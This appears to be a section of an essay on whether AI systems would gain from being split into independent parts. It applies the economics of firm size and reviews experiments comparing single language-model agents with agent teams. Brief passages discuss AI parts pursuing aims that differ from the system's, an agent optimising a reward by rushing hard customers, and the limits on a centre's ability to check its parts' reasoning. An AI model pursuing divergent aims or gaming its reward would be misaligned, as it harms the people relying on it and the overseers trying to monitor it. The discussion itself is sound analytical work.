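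An independent shipping part would do equally well, again averaging 9.9. The centre could send the same message as advice, and the part would follow it because it wants the same result and has no reason to suspect a trick. So when the parts share the centre's aims and beliefs, dividing the work can be justified, but making the parts independent has no advantage over delegation. F is at most D, and the system would still incur S.

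Having to exchange messages may make agents less successful, though, even when their goals don't conflict. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on problems drawn from legal, financial, medical and software documents. One problem required the agents to work out a payroll tax using facts such as the $5,012 a worker had received. A single model with all the necessary facts succeeded 22.9 percentage points more often than a team whose members held one fact each. The team's success rate fell by a further 19.9 points when its members had to find their facts in longer documents.

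These problems were unusually hard on teams because, by design, no member could solve one alone. A drug-discovery part and a shipping part would rarely depend on each other so heavily. Park and colleagues also found that training improved the teams' decisions, even though the training rewarded only the final decision, so some of the loss may come from lack of practice. In the main comparison, a coordinator made the decision and chose who spoke, so the experiment compares an undivided process with delegation.

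Team theory assumes that everyone in an organisation shares the same aims, which leaves out most of what goes wrong in companies. Groves points out in *Incentives in Teams* (1973) that employees far down a large organisation may pursue aims quite different from the organisation's, particularly when its leaders cannot monitor them. If the parts of an AI system had aims that differed from the system's in this way, promises and ownership would matter again.

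The members of a team must also share beliefs. Suppose that the centre and the shipping part both want the cargo to arrive on time, but the centre wrongly trusts an old map. An independent shipping part could ignore the centre's advice, while one under the centre's control would have to follow its order. Independence helps here even though both have the same aim. But the operator could get the same benefit by taking away only the centre's power over routes, without moving the budget, the passwords or the power to shut the part down.

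## Would the limits on the size of firms also limit an AI system?

Most explanations of why firms stop growing concern people, who want different things and can absorb only so much information. Whether a consolidated AI system would face the same limits depends on how much its parts resemble people in these ways. The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, used the history of firms to argue that people overestimate how large and unified productive systems become. But Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that copies of one AI with the same aims would avoid most of the costs that stop firms growing. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly any mental task a person can.

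### Many services or one agent

Hanson was commenting on *Reframing Superintelligence*, by the engineer Eric Drexler (2019). Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each of which does a defined task within limits of time and resources. One such service is translation. Another is developing new services, so the collection could eventually do anything that a single general agent could do. Drexler argues that the single agent would be no simpler, because it would need all the same abilities, plus some way of coordinating them, inside one system. Engineers usually combine separate components instead. A self-driving car that takes spoken directions, for example, has separate parts for vision, planning and speech recognition.

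Hanson calls a set of tasks a "lump" if breaking it up would make the work much less efficient. How concentrated AI becomes depends partly on how large these lumps are. Firms also have to judge which tasks belong together when they decide whether to make something or buy it. A carmaker may design its own engines, because engine and car have to change together, but buy its tyres from a supplier under an ordinary contract. Hanson says smaller firms tend to be more efficient unless there is a reason of this kind to be large. Most scholars now doubt that even unregulated firms would grow as large as Marx and Engels expected, with a monopolist dominating each industry and the monopolists merging into a few giants. Beginning programmers similarly overestimate how easily they can build a large system with little internal structure. Hanson thinks people who expect AI to be one unified thing are ignoring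 both lessons.

Rohin Shah, in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, drew the opposite lesson from recent AI research. In computer vision and language processing, researchers had got better results by training one network on the whole task than by designing separate parts and joining them. Shah agreed that services would probably come first, because structured approaches tend to be ready sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build one. Hanson quotes another critic, who adds that many complex tasks do not separate cleanly and that services needing similar abilities might work better as one. Hanson replies that even the best machine-learning systems contain a lot of structure, and that much larger ones will need more.

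Large language models have since given each side some support. One trained network can translate, write code and answer medical questions, which is closer to what Shah expected. Yet developers often run many copies of the same network with different instructions and tools, so the working system still has parts. Drexler still described general intelligence as something a flexible system of services can have in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written four years after his report.

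Shah's objection compares an undivided process (U) with divided work, but it doesn't address who should control the parts. One of Drexler's services coordinates the others, and a single owner could direct them all, which would be delegation (D). Hanson's historical argument, by contrast, concerns independent suppliers, since firms that buy from each other cannot give each other orders. To apply Hanson's argument to AI, we need to know why firms stayed small.

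### Copies that want the same thing

Dai begins with the benefits of size. Some are familiar, such as spreading a fixed cost over more output. Another comes from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose carrying a load of ore costs a railway 10 but it charges 18, and the mine would gain only 15 from the delivery. The mine does not ship the ore, and the two companies miss a combined gain of 5. If one company owned both, it could charge itself 10 and ship the ore.

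The cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, and at some size it cancels these benefits. Dai attributes most of that cost to differences in what people want. Employees need monitoring, job applicants pay for credentials to prove their ability, and people conceal what they know when honesty would cost them money. He argues that these costs would almost vanish if every worker were an AI trying to do what the chief executive wanted. On grounds of efficiency alone, he sees no reason why copies of one AGI should not control the whole economy.

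Concealed information can prevent a worthwhile trade even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a seller has a product that costs 4 to make and two possible buyers, one who values it at 10 and one who values it at 6. If she must charge both the same price, she earns 6 by charging 10 and only 4 by charging 6, so she charges 10 and the second buyer doesn't buy. If she knew what each would pay, she could charge them different prices and sell to both, but each buyer has a reason to name a low figure. Copies of an AI that share an aim could tell each other the truth.

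Hanson's own account of large firms helps Dai's case. In an earlier post, *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, Hanson compares a dozen separate companies with a dozen divisions of one company. The divisions have the same accounts and incentives as the companies, investors can buy tracking stock in each, and the chief executive practises selective intervention, as in Williamson's puzzle. Hanson finds it more plausible that chief executives won't let divisions match independent firms than that divisions can't. An executive who mostly leaves the divisions alone has less to do than their managers and perhaps deserves less pay. To justify a higher salary, she has reason to interfere more than is good for the firm.

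An AI centre with no salary or status to protect would not have that reason. If Hanson is right about executives, much of what kept firms small may not apply to AI, so the history of firms is weaker evidence for his view of AI than it first appears. Dai, however, recalls that many intellectuals once predicted from theory that central planning would outperform markets, and he calls this a warning about predictions like his own.

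### Objections to Dai, and his answers

In the comments on Dai's post, Shah accepted that shared aims would remove the losses from conflicting interests, but pointed out that the parts of an AI may still differ in knowledge and skills. At large companies, he had shared the company's goals but could not easily understand its enormous plan. Explaining the full plan to everyone might take more effort than it was worth, even among perfectly loyal agents.

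Dai answered with Hanson's comparison. If communication costs are high, the parts of a large system can work like separate companies, with a centre that intervenes only when this brings a gain. The system then keeps some benefits of size, such as efficient internal prices, and its communication costs are no higher than those of separate companies. So costs unrelated to differences in aims would not stop a single AGI from being the most efficient way to organise an economy. This answer works only if the centre can tell when to intervene.

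Shah then raised the loss of competition. When separate companies do the same job, customers drop the bad ones and observers learn which methods work, whereas the divisions of one firm survive or fail together. Dai replied that each division could keep its own profit-and-loss account, and the centre could close one whose losses exceeded its benefits to the rest of the firm, though he admitted that those benefits might be hard to judge. Shah had assumed that each division would become the only supplier of its product, so the firm would have nothing to replace it with. He was unsure of that assumption and guessed that the effect was small.

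The objection may matter more for AI than either of them allowed. A centre can keep several parts competing on the same task, but if they are copies of one model, they may all use the same bad method, and the centre would learn little by closing the worst one. Drexler similarly thinks quality control depends on having independent evaluators, testers and competitors. A centre could get some of that variety by controlling several differently trained models, but it would then lose part of the guarantee of shared aims that Dai's argument relies on.

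Dai's argument also does not cover services trained separately for different tasks. Shah suggested that such services would have conflicts of interest much like those between an employer and an employee. Dai agreed, and so expected competition to favour unified agents over Drexler's services. He thought that copies of one AGI could specialise and "probably" keep the same aims. His argument relies heavily on this assumption, because a system that does many kinds of work needs specialists.

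Shah ended up more convinced that conflicts of interest hurt companies much more than their other problems do. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had told him that people whose values match perfectly can still coordinate badly, and Dai could not find out which other causes Hanson had in mind. In the experiments by Park and colleagues described earlier, teams of language models had no conflicting goals but still did worse when they had to pool facts, which suggests one such cause. A participant in another online discussion, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, doubts that an AI would find it trivial to cooperate even with a near-copy of itself.

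### Limits that seem to belong to people

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for the National Bureau of Economic Research, lists the usual explanations of why one big firm does not produce everything, including transaction costs, agency problems and bureaucracy. To Hadfield and Koh, the underlying obstacles seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI. People speak and read slowly and know more than they can put into words, whereas AI agents can exchange information almost instantly. Most people would also rather work less, while developers can in principle reward an agent in ways that leave it no reason to slack.

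They see further reasons for growth. An AI agent's work generates data that a firm can use to train it, and the firm can copy the improvement to all its other agents. Production may therefore become cheaper as the firm produces more. If training in one field also helps in others, the firm has a reason to enter new industries.

AI agents might not shirk, but a firm can't assume that. Hadfield and Koh warn that developers cannot be sure what their agents are optimising. A reward, like a contract, can't cover every situation. An agent trained to maximise the number of customers served might rush the difficult ones, harming the firm as much as laziness would. Hadfield and Koh therefore make their prediction about the size of firms conditional on AI agents coordinating and resolving incentive problems more efficiently than people do.

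### Recording what the local manager knows

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because planners cannot collect the knowledge they need. Much of that knowledge is local, changes quickly or is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to this argument when AI can record such knowledge and analyse more of it. They use the property-rights theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore, in which ownership affects how much people invest.

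In the model, two local managers work with a headquarters. In a café franchise, for example, each manager can invest in learning what people in his neighbourhood like to eat. The three then share the proceeds, and each receives the average of what it would add to the group across every order in which the three could join. The two managers can't produce anything together without headquarters.

The ownership of the cafés changes a manager's incentive to invest. Let V be the extra value that his investment would create if he worked with headquarters in his café alone. He joins before headquarters in half of the possible orders. In those cases he can get only αV, where α is the fraction he could achieve by himself, and only if he owns the café. In another sixth of the orders he joins after headquarters but before the other manager. The investment is then worth V to him if he owns his café, or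 λV if headquarters owns both, where λ is the gain from running them together. In the remaining third he joins last, and ownership makes no difference. Central ownership therefore gives him the stronger incentive if

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as strong an incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better if this condition holds. If a manager could achieve a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to raise the return on his investment by more than 60%.

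The result changes if a manager has knowledge he cannot pass on and his café is useless without it. When headquarters works with only one manager, the other café then adds nothing because its manager is absent. Owning both cafés no longer strengthens anyone's incentives, but taking a café from its manager still weakens that manager's incentives, so the managers should own the cafés, as Hayek's argument implies. Once AI can learn local tastes from sales records, headquarters can have the knowledge as well as the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

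Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then let headquarters process information from only K of its N cafés. With equally productive managers, central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, central control is worthwhile only if λ exceeds about 1.24 when headquarters can process all ten cafés, or 2.49 when it can process only five. AI that raises K, the number headquarters can process, therefore makes central control worthwhile for smaller gains from coordination.

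Some retailers centralised long before modern AI. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, what to bake and when to give away samples. Walmart began linking its stores by satellite in 1987, and its head office came to decide what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers' share of the industry has grown from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These facts fit the model, but the growth in market share is only weak evidence for it, because computers could have helped large retailers in many other ways. The cookie stores are more direct evidence that recording local knowledge can move decisions to the centre, although headquarters took those decisions from its own managers, not from independent firms.

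If the parts of an AI system have no private interests, local ownership has no benefit in this model, as in the yacht example. Hayek's argument still supports giving decisions to whichever part has the knowledge, but a centre can do this by delegating. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that AI agents may still need their own control rights, because even machines can't write contracts for every event. But a centre can authorise a part to deal with surprises and keep the power to overrule it later.

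### Why concentration can rise suddenly

If AI lowers the cost of being large, firms could grow abruptly rather than gradually. *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2023) shows how this can happen. In its model, firms own scarce capabilities that determine how well they compete in different markets. Firms can merge, spin off some of their capabilities as a new firm, or acquire capabilities that nobody yet owns. The structure of the industry is stable if no such move would be profitable. The paper gives an upper and a lower bound on the size of the largest firm in a stable structure. Both bounds can jump as markets come to value more of the same capabilities.

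A much simpler example shows how a small change could have such a large effect. There are twelve capabilities, each worth 10 on its own. Every pair owned by the same firm adds b to its profits, because some market needs both, and costs 2 to manage together. A firm with all twelve has 66 pairs, so it earns 6.6 less than twelve separate firms would if b is 1.9, and 6.6 more if b is 2.1. Every merger loses money when b is below 2 and makes money when b is above 2, so the best structure changes directly from twelve firms to one. If management costs rose faster than the number of pairs, firms would grow more gradually.

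The cost of reorganising can also make the outcome depend on history. Suppose any reorganisation costs 5 and b is 1.95. Breaking up the large firm would gain only 3.3, so it stays whole. But if the industry had started as twelve firms, they would stay separate. Both structures are stable in the same conditions, so finding that a system is undivided is not evidence that this is its best structure.

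Hadfield and Koh expect AI to push firms towards the jump by reducing the cost of managing different capabilities together and by making the same capabilities useful in more markets, as when one AI model helps with both drug discovery and shipping. However, Chen and colleagues model moves that are profitable for firms, and a merger can be profitable because it lets a firm raise its prices. That kind of gain would not count in the test for a split.

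### Motives and finite computation

The limits on the size of firms come either from what people want or from how much information anyone can process. Processing limits apply to any physical system, but limits that come from what people want apply to an AI system only under further assumptions about its parts.

| Limit on the firm | Main cause | When it applies to an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Motivation | If a part scores better by doing less or worse work |
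| Private information | Motivation | If a part gains by concealing or slanting what it knows |
| Communication | Computation | Always, though the cost may be small |
| Attention | Computation | Always |
| Layers of hierarchy | Both | Summaries and delays always; deliberate distortion only if parts gain by it |

Private information is harder to classify than the table suggests, because motivation is only one of its causes. A division manager may hide a bad forecast to protect his budget, or he may not have had time to send it. An honest AI part would send the forecast when asked, but someone would still have to ask, and the answer would take time to send and read.

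Machines communicate quickly, but no faster than light. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention trading programs and military drones that may have to react within milliseconds, and vehicles on Mars that have to act before a signal from Earth can reach them. The pattern of communication also matters. If each of ten parts sends messages to every other part, the system needs 90 one-way channels. Connecting each part only to a centre takes ten links, but then everything has to pass through the centre.

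Limited attention may be the most durable of these constraints. AI systems can already read far more than a chief executive, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe models that take in hundreds to a couple of thousand pages at once. But the parts of the system are also AI, and they write faster than people. If a thousand parts each produce reasoning as fast as the centre can check it, the centre can check only a thousandth of the total. Faster chips speed up both sides and leave that fraction unchanged. The centre could check more by taking computing power from the parts, but then they would do less work.

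Hierarchies arise partly from this shortage of attention. If a thousand parts each write a page a day and the centre can read only ten pages, it needs others to summarise. A hundred summarisers could each turn ten pages into one, and ten more could do the same with the resulting hundred, leaving the centre ten pages to read. The centre will miss most of the detail even if everyone is honest, and in a company, managers may slant the summaries. If each layer of summarising takes an hour, the centre's information will be at least two hours old. An AI system that could read all thousand pages would need neither layer, but as the number of parts grew, it would eventually need them again.

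These computational limits are good reasons to divide the work and let the parts make decisions without asking the centre, but they don't by themselves justify fragmentation. A centre that intervenes using old information can do harm. For example, if it receives a report of a blocked road two hours late, it may send a lorry the long way round after the road has reopened. Making the lorry's controller independent would prevent this, but so would putting an expiry time on every order or letting the controller ignore orders based on older information than its own.

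## When do several AI agents do better than one?

Researchers can compare a single AI agent with a team of agents on the same task, whereas they can't run the same company, such as General Electric, both whole and split up. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, often with tools such as a web browser. Most of these experiments compare an undivided process with delegation, so they measure the difference between U and D in the test for a split. They are also the most direct evidence on how much the limits of attention and communication matter in practice.

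### Why one agent should be able to match any team

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start with a proof that a team cannot beat a single agent that has all the information and uses it perfectly. Let Y be the correct answer to a question and C the context, which is everything the agent can read, including its own earlier reasoning. In a team, the member who gives the final answer sees only M, the messages that other members have made from C. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

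I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but cannot add any.

The rest of the proof shows that a single agent with C can imitate any team. Suppose a team turns C into messages by some method, then turns the messages into an answer by some rule. The single agent could write the same messages to itself and apply the same rule, and it would be right exactly as often as the team. Its lowest possible error rate is therefore never higher than the team's, and it might be lower if the agent can find a better method.

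The proof has the same form as Williamson's puzzle, in which a large firm can copy whatever small ones do. Both arguments assume the copier can do everything it copies. This is doubtful for an AI agent, which may not make full use of what it has read. The proof also treats C as fixed and ignores how long the work takes. A team that searches the web in five directions at once may find things that a single agent would not have time to look for.

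To test the prediction, Tran and Kiela put the same cap on the "thinking tokens" of single agents and of teams. These are the fragments of text that a model produces while it reasons, before it answers. Four models answered questions that required them to link several facts. In the main team design, a planner broke the question into steps, a series of workers took one step each, and another agent combined their results. Four other designs used debates, assigned roles, parallel subtasks or several separate attempts. Average accuracy was:

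| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% (debate) |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% (debate) |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% (assigned roles) |

The teams did better at 100 tokens, but neither they nor the single agent could reason usefully with so few. At every larger budget, the single agent was either the best or statistically tied with the best, and it used fewer tokens than the teams. At 10,000 tokens, the better team designs did almost as well as the single agent, so the results are stronger evidence that teams are unnecessary for such questions than that they perform worse.

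The two arrangements also failed in different ways. Of 1,175 questions given to the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124, and only the sequential team was right on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates as the single agent. This helped when the single agent had given up too early, but hurt when the team drifted from the question. None of the agents had tools, though, so the test didn't cover gathering new information, where a team seems most likely to help.

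### When one agent has too much to read

Language models often overlook or misread things in a long or confusing context. In Tran and Kiela's notation, an agent that does this works from a damaged version of C. The inequality guarantees that C contains at least as much information as M, but the damaged version may contain less. A team that filters the material well could then do better than a single agent.

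They tested this by corrupting the text that the agents read. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team. At 70%, the team was clearly better. Blanking out tokens had a similar effect. But when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent kept its lead throughout. The team seems to help when relevant information is hard to tell from misleading information, not just when there is more to read. Few real documents are 70% corrupted, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often it matters.

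A task's length can still matter when each step depends on earlier ones. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the errors an agent makes as its history grows with the errors that arise when it hands the work to a fresh agent. The researchers measured both on a ledger-reconciliation task and calculated how long the task would have to be before a chain of agents, each handling five steps, did better than a single agent.

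A chain of agents can overtake a single agent as a task gets longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent in the chain does five steps and then hands off to a fresh one, and that each set of five steps and each handoff has a 95% chance of success. The single agent also has a 95% chance of completing its first five steps without error, but its chance falls to 91% for the next five, 87% for the third five and 83% for the fourth. After ten steps, the single agent is slightly ahead, at 86.5% to 85.7%. The chain leads by 77.4% to 75.2% after fifteen steps and by 69.8% to 62.4% after twenty.

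An agent's limited context is the closest AI counterpart to a manager's limited attention. Feldman thought that parent companies invested better after a spin-off because their managers had one fewer business to study. An agent with less in its context may work better for a similar reason, but a centre can arrange that without giving up control, by handing part of the task to a sub-agent.

A team may not be necessary even then. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) turned small teams into single agents. For school mathematics, the team had one agent to break a problem down, another to solve it and a third to check the solution. The single agent did all three jobs in one response by following written instructions for each, which Li calls skills. Across three benchmarks, the single agents' accuracy ranged from two points lower than the teams'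 to four points higher, and they used 54% fewer tokens on average and took about half as long.

According to Li, this conversion works only if the members can take turns, see the same history and run on the same model. A single agent cannot faithfully reproduce a team whose members have private information or opposing aims, or a team that relies on separate attempts at the same problem. Private information and separate aims are two ways parts can be independent, so this is one case where a more thorough division could add something that a single agent lacks.

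The single agent also has to choose the right skill. In a test with made-up libraries of skills, Li found that the share of correct choices fitted the formula

accuracy = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ),

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how sharply it falls. The estimates of κ were about 84 for GPT-4o and 92 for GPT-4o-mini. Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Similar skills did much of the damage. With 20 clearly different skills, accuracy was 100%, and replacing them with ten pairs of lookalikes cut it by 18 to 30 points.

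Letting the agent choose a category first and then a skill within it restored much of the accuracy. With large libraries, GPT-4o-mini improved from about 45% to 83–85%, and GPT-4o from about 63% to 72%. Companies group their businesses into divisions for much the same reason, but here one model made both choices, so the hierarchy did not need a second agent. Both models date from 2024, and current ones can probably handle more skills, so the values of κ seem less likely to last than the effect of similarity.

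### Which tasks are worth dividing?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents on tasks that require action, such as browsing the web and fixing software. They first posted the study in December 2025 with 180 configurations and have since expanded it to 260. Each configuration is one model working in one arrangement on one benchmark. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five arrangements:

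- Single: one agent does everything.
- Independent: several agents work without contact, and the system joins their answers together without checking them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts and checks the results.
- Decentralised: the agents discuss the task with each other until they agree.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator is in charge, but the agents can also talk directly.

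"Independent" in this list means only that the agents do not communicate. The same designers gave them their task and collected their answers, so the agents were not independent in control, resources or aims.

With total work capped at the same level, results ranged from very good to very bad. On financial analysis, single agents succeeded 34.9% of the time and centralised teams 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. This work is easy to divide because one agent can study regulation and news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings.

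On a planning test set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time, hybrid teams 34.6%, and non-communicating teams 17.0%, which is 70.0% below the single agents' rate. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe and another check supplies that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the teams scored 0.3% below the single agents, but very few of the tasks had results close to that average.

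Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. This rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 cases on the two benchmarks they added later. However, under stricter tests, the evidence for the term in their statistical model that produces the turning point is only suggestive. A team also doesn't always help when a single agent scores low. Single agents did about as badly on command-line tasks (34.4%) as on financial analysis, but a centralised team made the command-line results 19.2% worse.

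The study reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the agents' working records, how much extra work their coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers they gave. Measured by failed tasks, teams had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of single agents. Having someone check the parts before combining them does seem to help, but far less than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests. Error amplification also did not significantly predict success once the researchers allowed for other features of coordination.

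Larger teams also had less time to think. The total number of turns, each a round of reasoning and response, rose roughly as

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

where n is the number of agents. By this formula, six agents need about 69 turns and ten need about 157. If the whole team has a fixed budget, each agent soon has very little left for its own work. Kim and colleagues put the practical limit at three or four agents.

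### More agents or more computing power?

A team usually runs its model many more times than a single agent does, so it may win simply because it had more attempts. A fairer comparison is to run the single agent several times and take its most common answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine published studies by this standard. A team had beaten a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with several separate attempts by the same model.

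In one of the audited studies, for example, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average and a debate among five agents 71.5%, so debating seemed to add 4.5 points. But a vote among the same five agents before they communicated was right 74.7% of the time, and it took less computation because it skipped the debate. A vote among five copies still divides the work in a sense, but the copies never have to coordinate.

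The audit is not a fair sample of all research on agent teams. Six of the nine studies set out to question the benefits of teams, and the separate attempts did not always use the same resources as the teams they replaced. In 38 of the 53 cases, the original advantage was small enough to be due to chance. However, an experiment outside the audit, *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), had a similar result. A team with a planner, an executor and a critic only tied with a single agent, at 73.9%, even when the team had two to three times as much computing power.

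Discussion can make answers worse because agents change correct answers as well as wrong ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models this with two probabilities: a round of discussion corrects a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b. Accuracy then moves towards

a / (a + b),

whatever it was at the start. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, this level is two thirds. A group that starts at 50% rises to 55% after one round, while a group that starts at 80% falls to 76%. This may be one reason why teams stop helping when a single agent is already good at the task, although the turning point would vary with a and b and need not be near 45%.

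The audit lists three conditions under which communication can still improve results. The agents may have different evidence. They may have an outside check, such as a program that tests code, which accepts correct changes much more often than wrong ones. Or they may run on different models that make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues briefly tested the third condition on a web-browsing benchmark and found that mixing models did not reliably help. Centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher.

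Giving agents different evidence may not help either, because they have to share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, choose between four candidates. All five saw facts that favoured the wrong candidate, while the facts in favour of the right one were spread among them. After a debate they chose correctly only 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. All five agents mentioned everything they knew in only 6% of cases. One agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. The model is weak by current standards, so newer ones may share evidence much better. But if one agent can easily hold all the evidence, there is little reason to divide it among several.

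### Large teams of newer models

Much of this evidence comes from models that are now a year or more old. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (Vals AI, October 2026) compared newer models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a coding benchmark. It tested each model as a single agent and as a team, at medium and at maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, and only one of the four comparisons, for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, showed a statistically significant difference in score. Vals AI suggests that an operator could instead spend the money on more reasoning by a single agent.

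Teams have done much better on open-ended problems that reward discovery. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared folder and no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a team that could communicate matched four times as many agents working separately. Teams of 33 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.0% of the tasks, against 4.6% for the best of 33 separate attempts, so extra attempts cannot explain the teams' advantage. On another problem, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best separate attempt and 2,461 for the best known human solution.

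When one member of such a team makes a breakthrough, the others can build on it instead of continuing with approaches that don't work. To do this, the team needs a way to recognise a breakthrough. Park, Kontonis and colleagues found that separate agents may do better when computing power is limited or progress is hard to measure. The need to recognise breakthroughs fits the audit's condition about outside checks. A smaller program or a solved puzzle is easy to verify, but a team arguing over a factual question often has nothing to check its answer against.

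*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) describes a similar case in theoretical physics, where teams of agents that could communicate outperformed isolated agents with the same instructions, quota and tools. On one search problem, the best score rose from 7.06 with five searching agents to 10.56 with 18, but only to 10.76 with 48, although the largest team finished in one hour instead of two. On a second problem, five agents did slightly better than 18. Beyond a certain size, extra agents may therefore save time without improving the result.

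Other experiments also found that gains level off, though at different sizes:

- With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports that going from one agent to 16 raised accuracy on a web-research benchmark from 38.1% to 65.3%. On a software benchmark the gains stopped after eight agents.
- In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), raising the maximum number of sub-agents from 8 to 48 changed accuracy on web research by at most 3.3 points. Separate copies of one model kept finding the same documents, so 20 of them were worth only about 4.6 searches that did not overlap.
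- Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of up to 32 agents build web applications. The number of tokens per agent was lowest at around eight agents, but the total kept rising as teams grew. A low figure per agent therefore does not mean that eight agents did the job most cheaply.

The shape of the task probably explains much of this variation. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, found that teams of language models follow laws that computer scientists already use for networks of computers. The best-known law of this kind is Amdahl's. If a fraction p of the work can proceed in parallel, n agents can speed it up by at most

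1 / (1 − p + p/n).

When p, the share of the work that can be done in parallel, is 0.9, ten agents are at most 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand are at most 9.9 times as fast. When p is 0.2, ten agents are at most 1.2 times as fast. These figures leave out the time agents spend coordinating. *SwarmBench* (2026) likewise found that the time a team saves depends on how well the lead agent arranges the parallel work, not on how many sub-agents run at once. *Avalon-M1* (2026) recounts a case in which having sixteen coding agents stopped helping when they all ran into the same large bug.

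Some tasks can nevertheless keep a very large team busy. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning a proof that a computer can check line by line. The agents ran on an early version of the model and worked together through a shared database. A long formal proof suits a team unusually well because it breaks into many smaller results and a program can verify each one. We can't tell from the project how a single agent with the same computing power would have done, but it does show that a limit of three or four agents applies only to small, fixed budgets.

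Whether a team of agents does better than one still depends on the task with newer models, but the expected limit on team size has not held up. A single agent with the same resources as a team still matches it on many self-contained problems. The evidence for teams is strongest for work that divides easily or involves a wide search, and for problems where an outside check can confirm progress.

### What changes when nobody is in charge?

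In nearly all these experiments, one group of designers built the whole team, gave its members a common goal and could stop them at any time. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), which tests whether agents still respect ethical limits in a group, describes its teams of Claude models this way. The gains from these teams, including the 28-point gain on financial analysis, therefore came from delegating work, not from making the agents independent.

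The closest thing to a test of whether independence helps is a comparison of centralised teams, which have an orchestrator, with decentralised teams, whose agents are equals. Across the six benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used, decentralised teams succeeded 47.7% of the time, centralised teams 46.3% and single agents 46.6%, so removing the orchestrator made little difference on average. Agents in the decentralised teams had some independence in control, because they could not overrule each other, but almost none in resources or aims, because the researchers had set them a shared budget and goal.

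Longer-lived agents may find it harder to do without a hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can use each other like tools, sending a clear request and getting back a clear result. They currently struggle to work together as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear chain of command. The fragments of a divided system would be such peers. Better training might remove the difficulty, but for now it adds to the coordination problems that the benefits of splitting up would have to outweigh.

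An experimenter could measure the value of independence itself by giving two teams of agents the same models, information, computing power and division of work. In one team, the orchestrator could overrule, reassign or stop the other agents. In the other, it could only advise them, and each agent would control its own share of the computing power. Any difference in the value of the teams' work would then come from who controls the agents and the computing power.

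## Do the parts of an AI system acquire aims of their own?

Most explanations of why companies split up assume that each division has private information and its own interests. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that sub-agents in teams of language models already have private information, but that this does no harm as long as they share the supervisor's aim and report truthfully.

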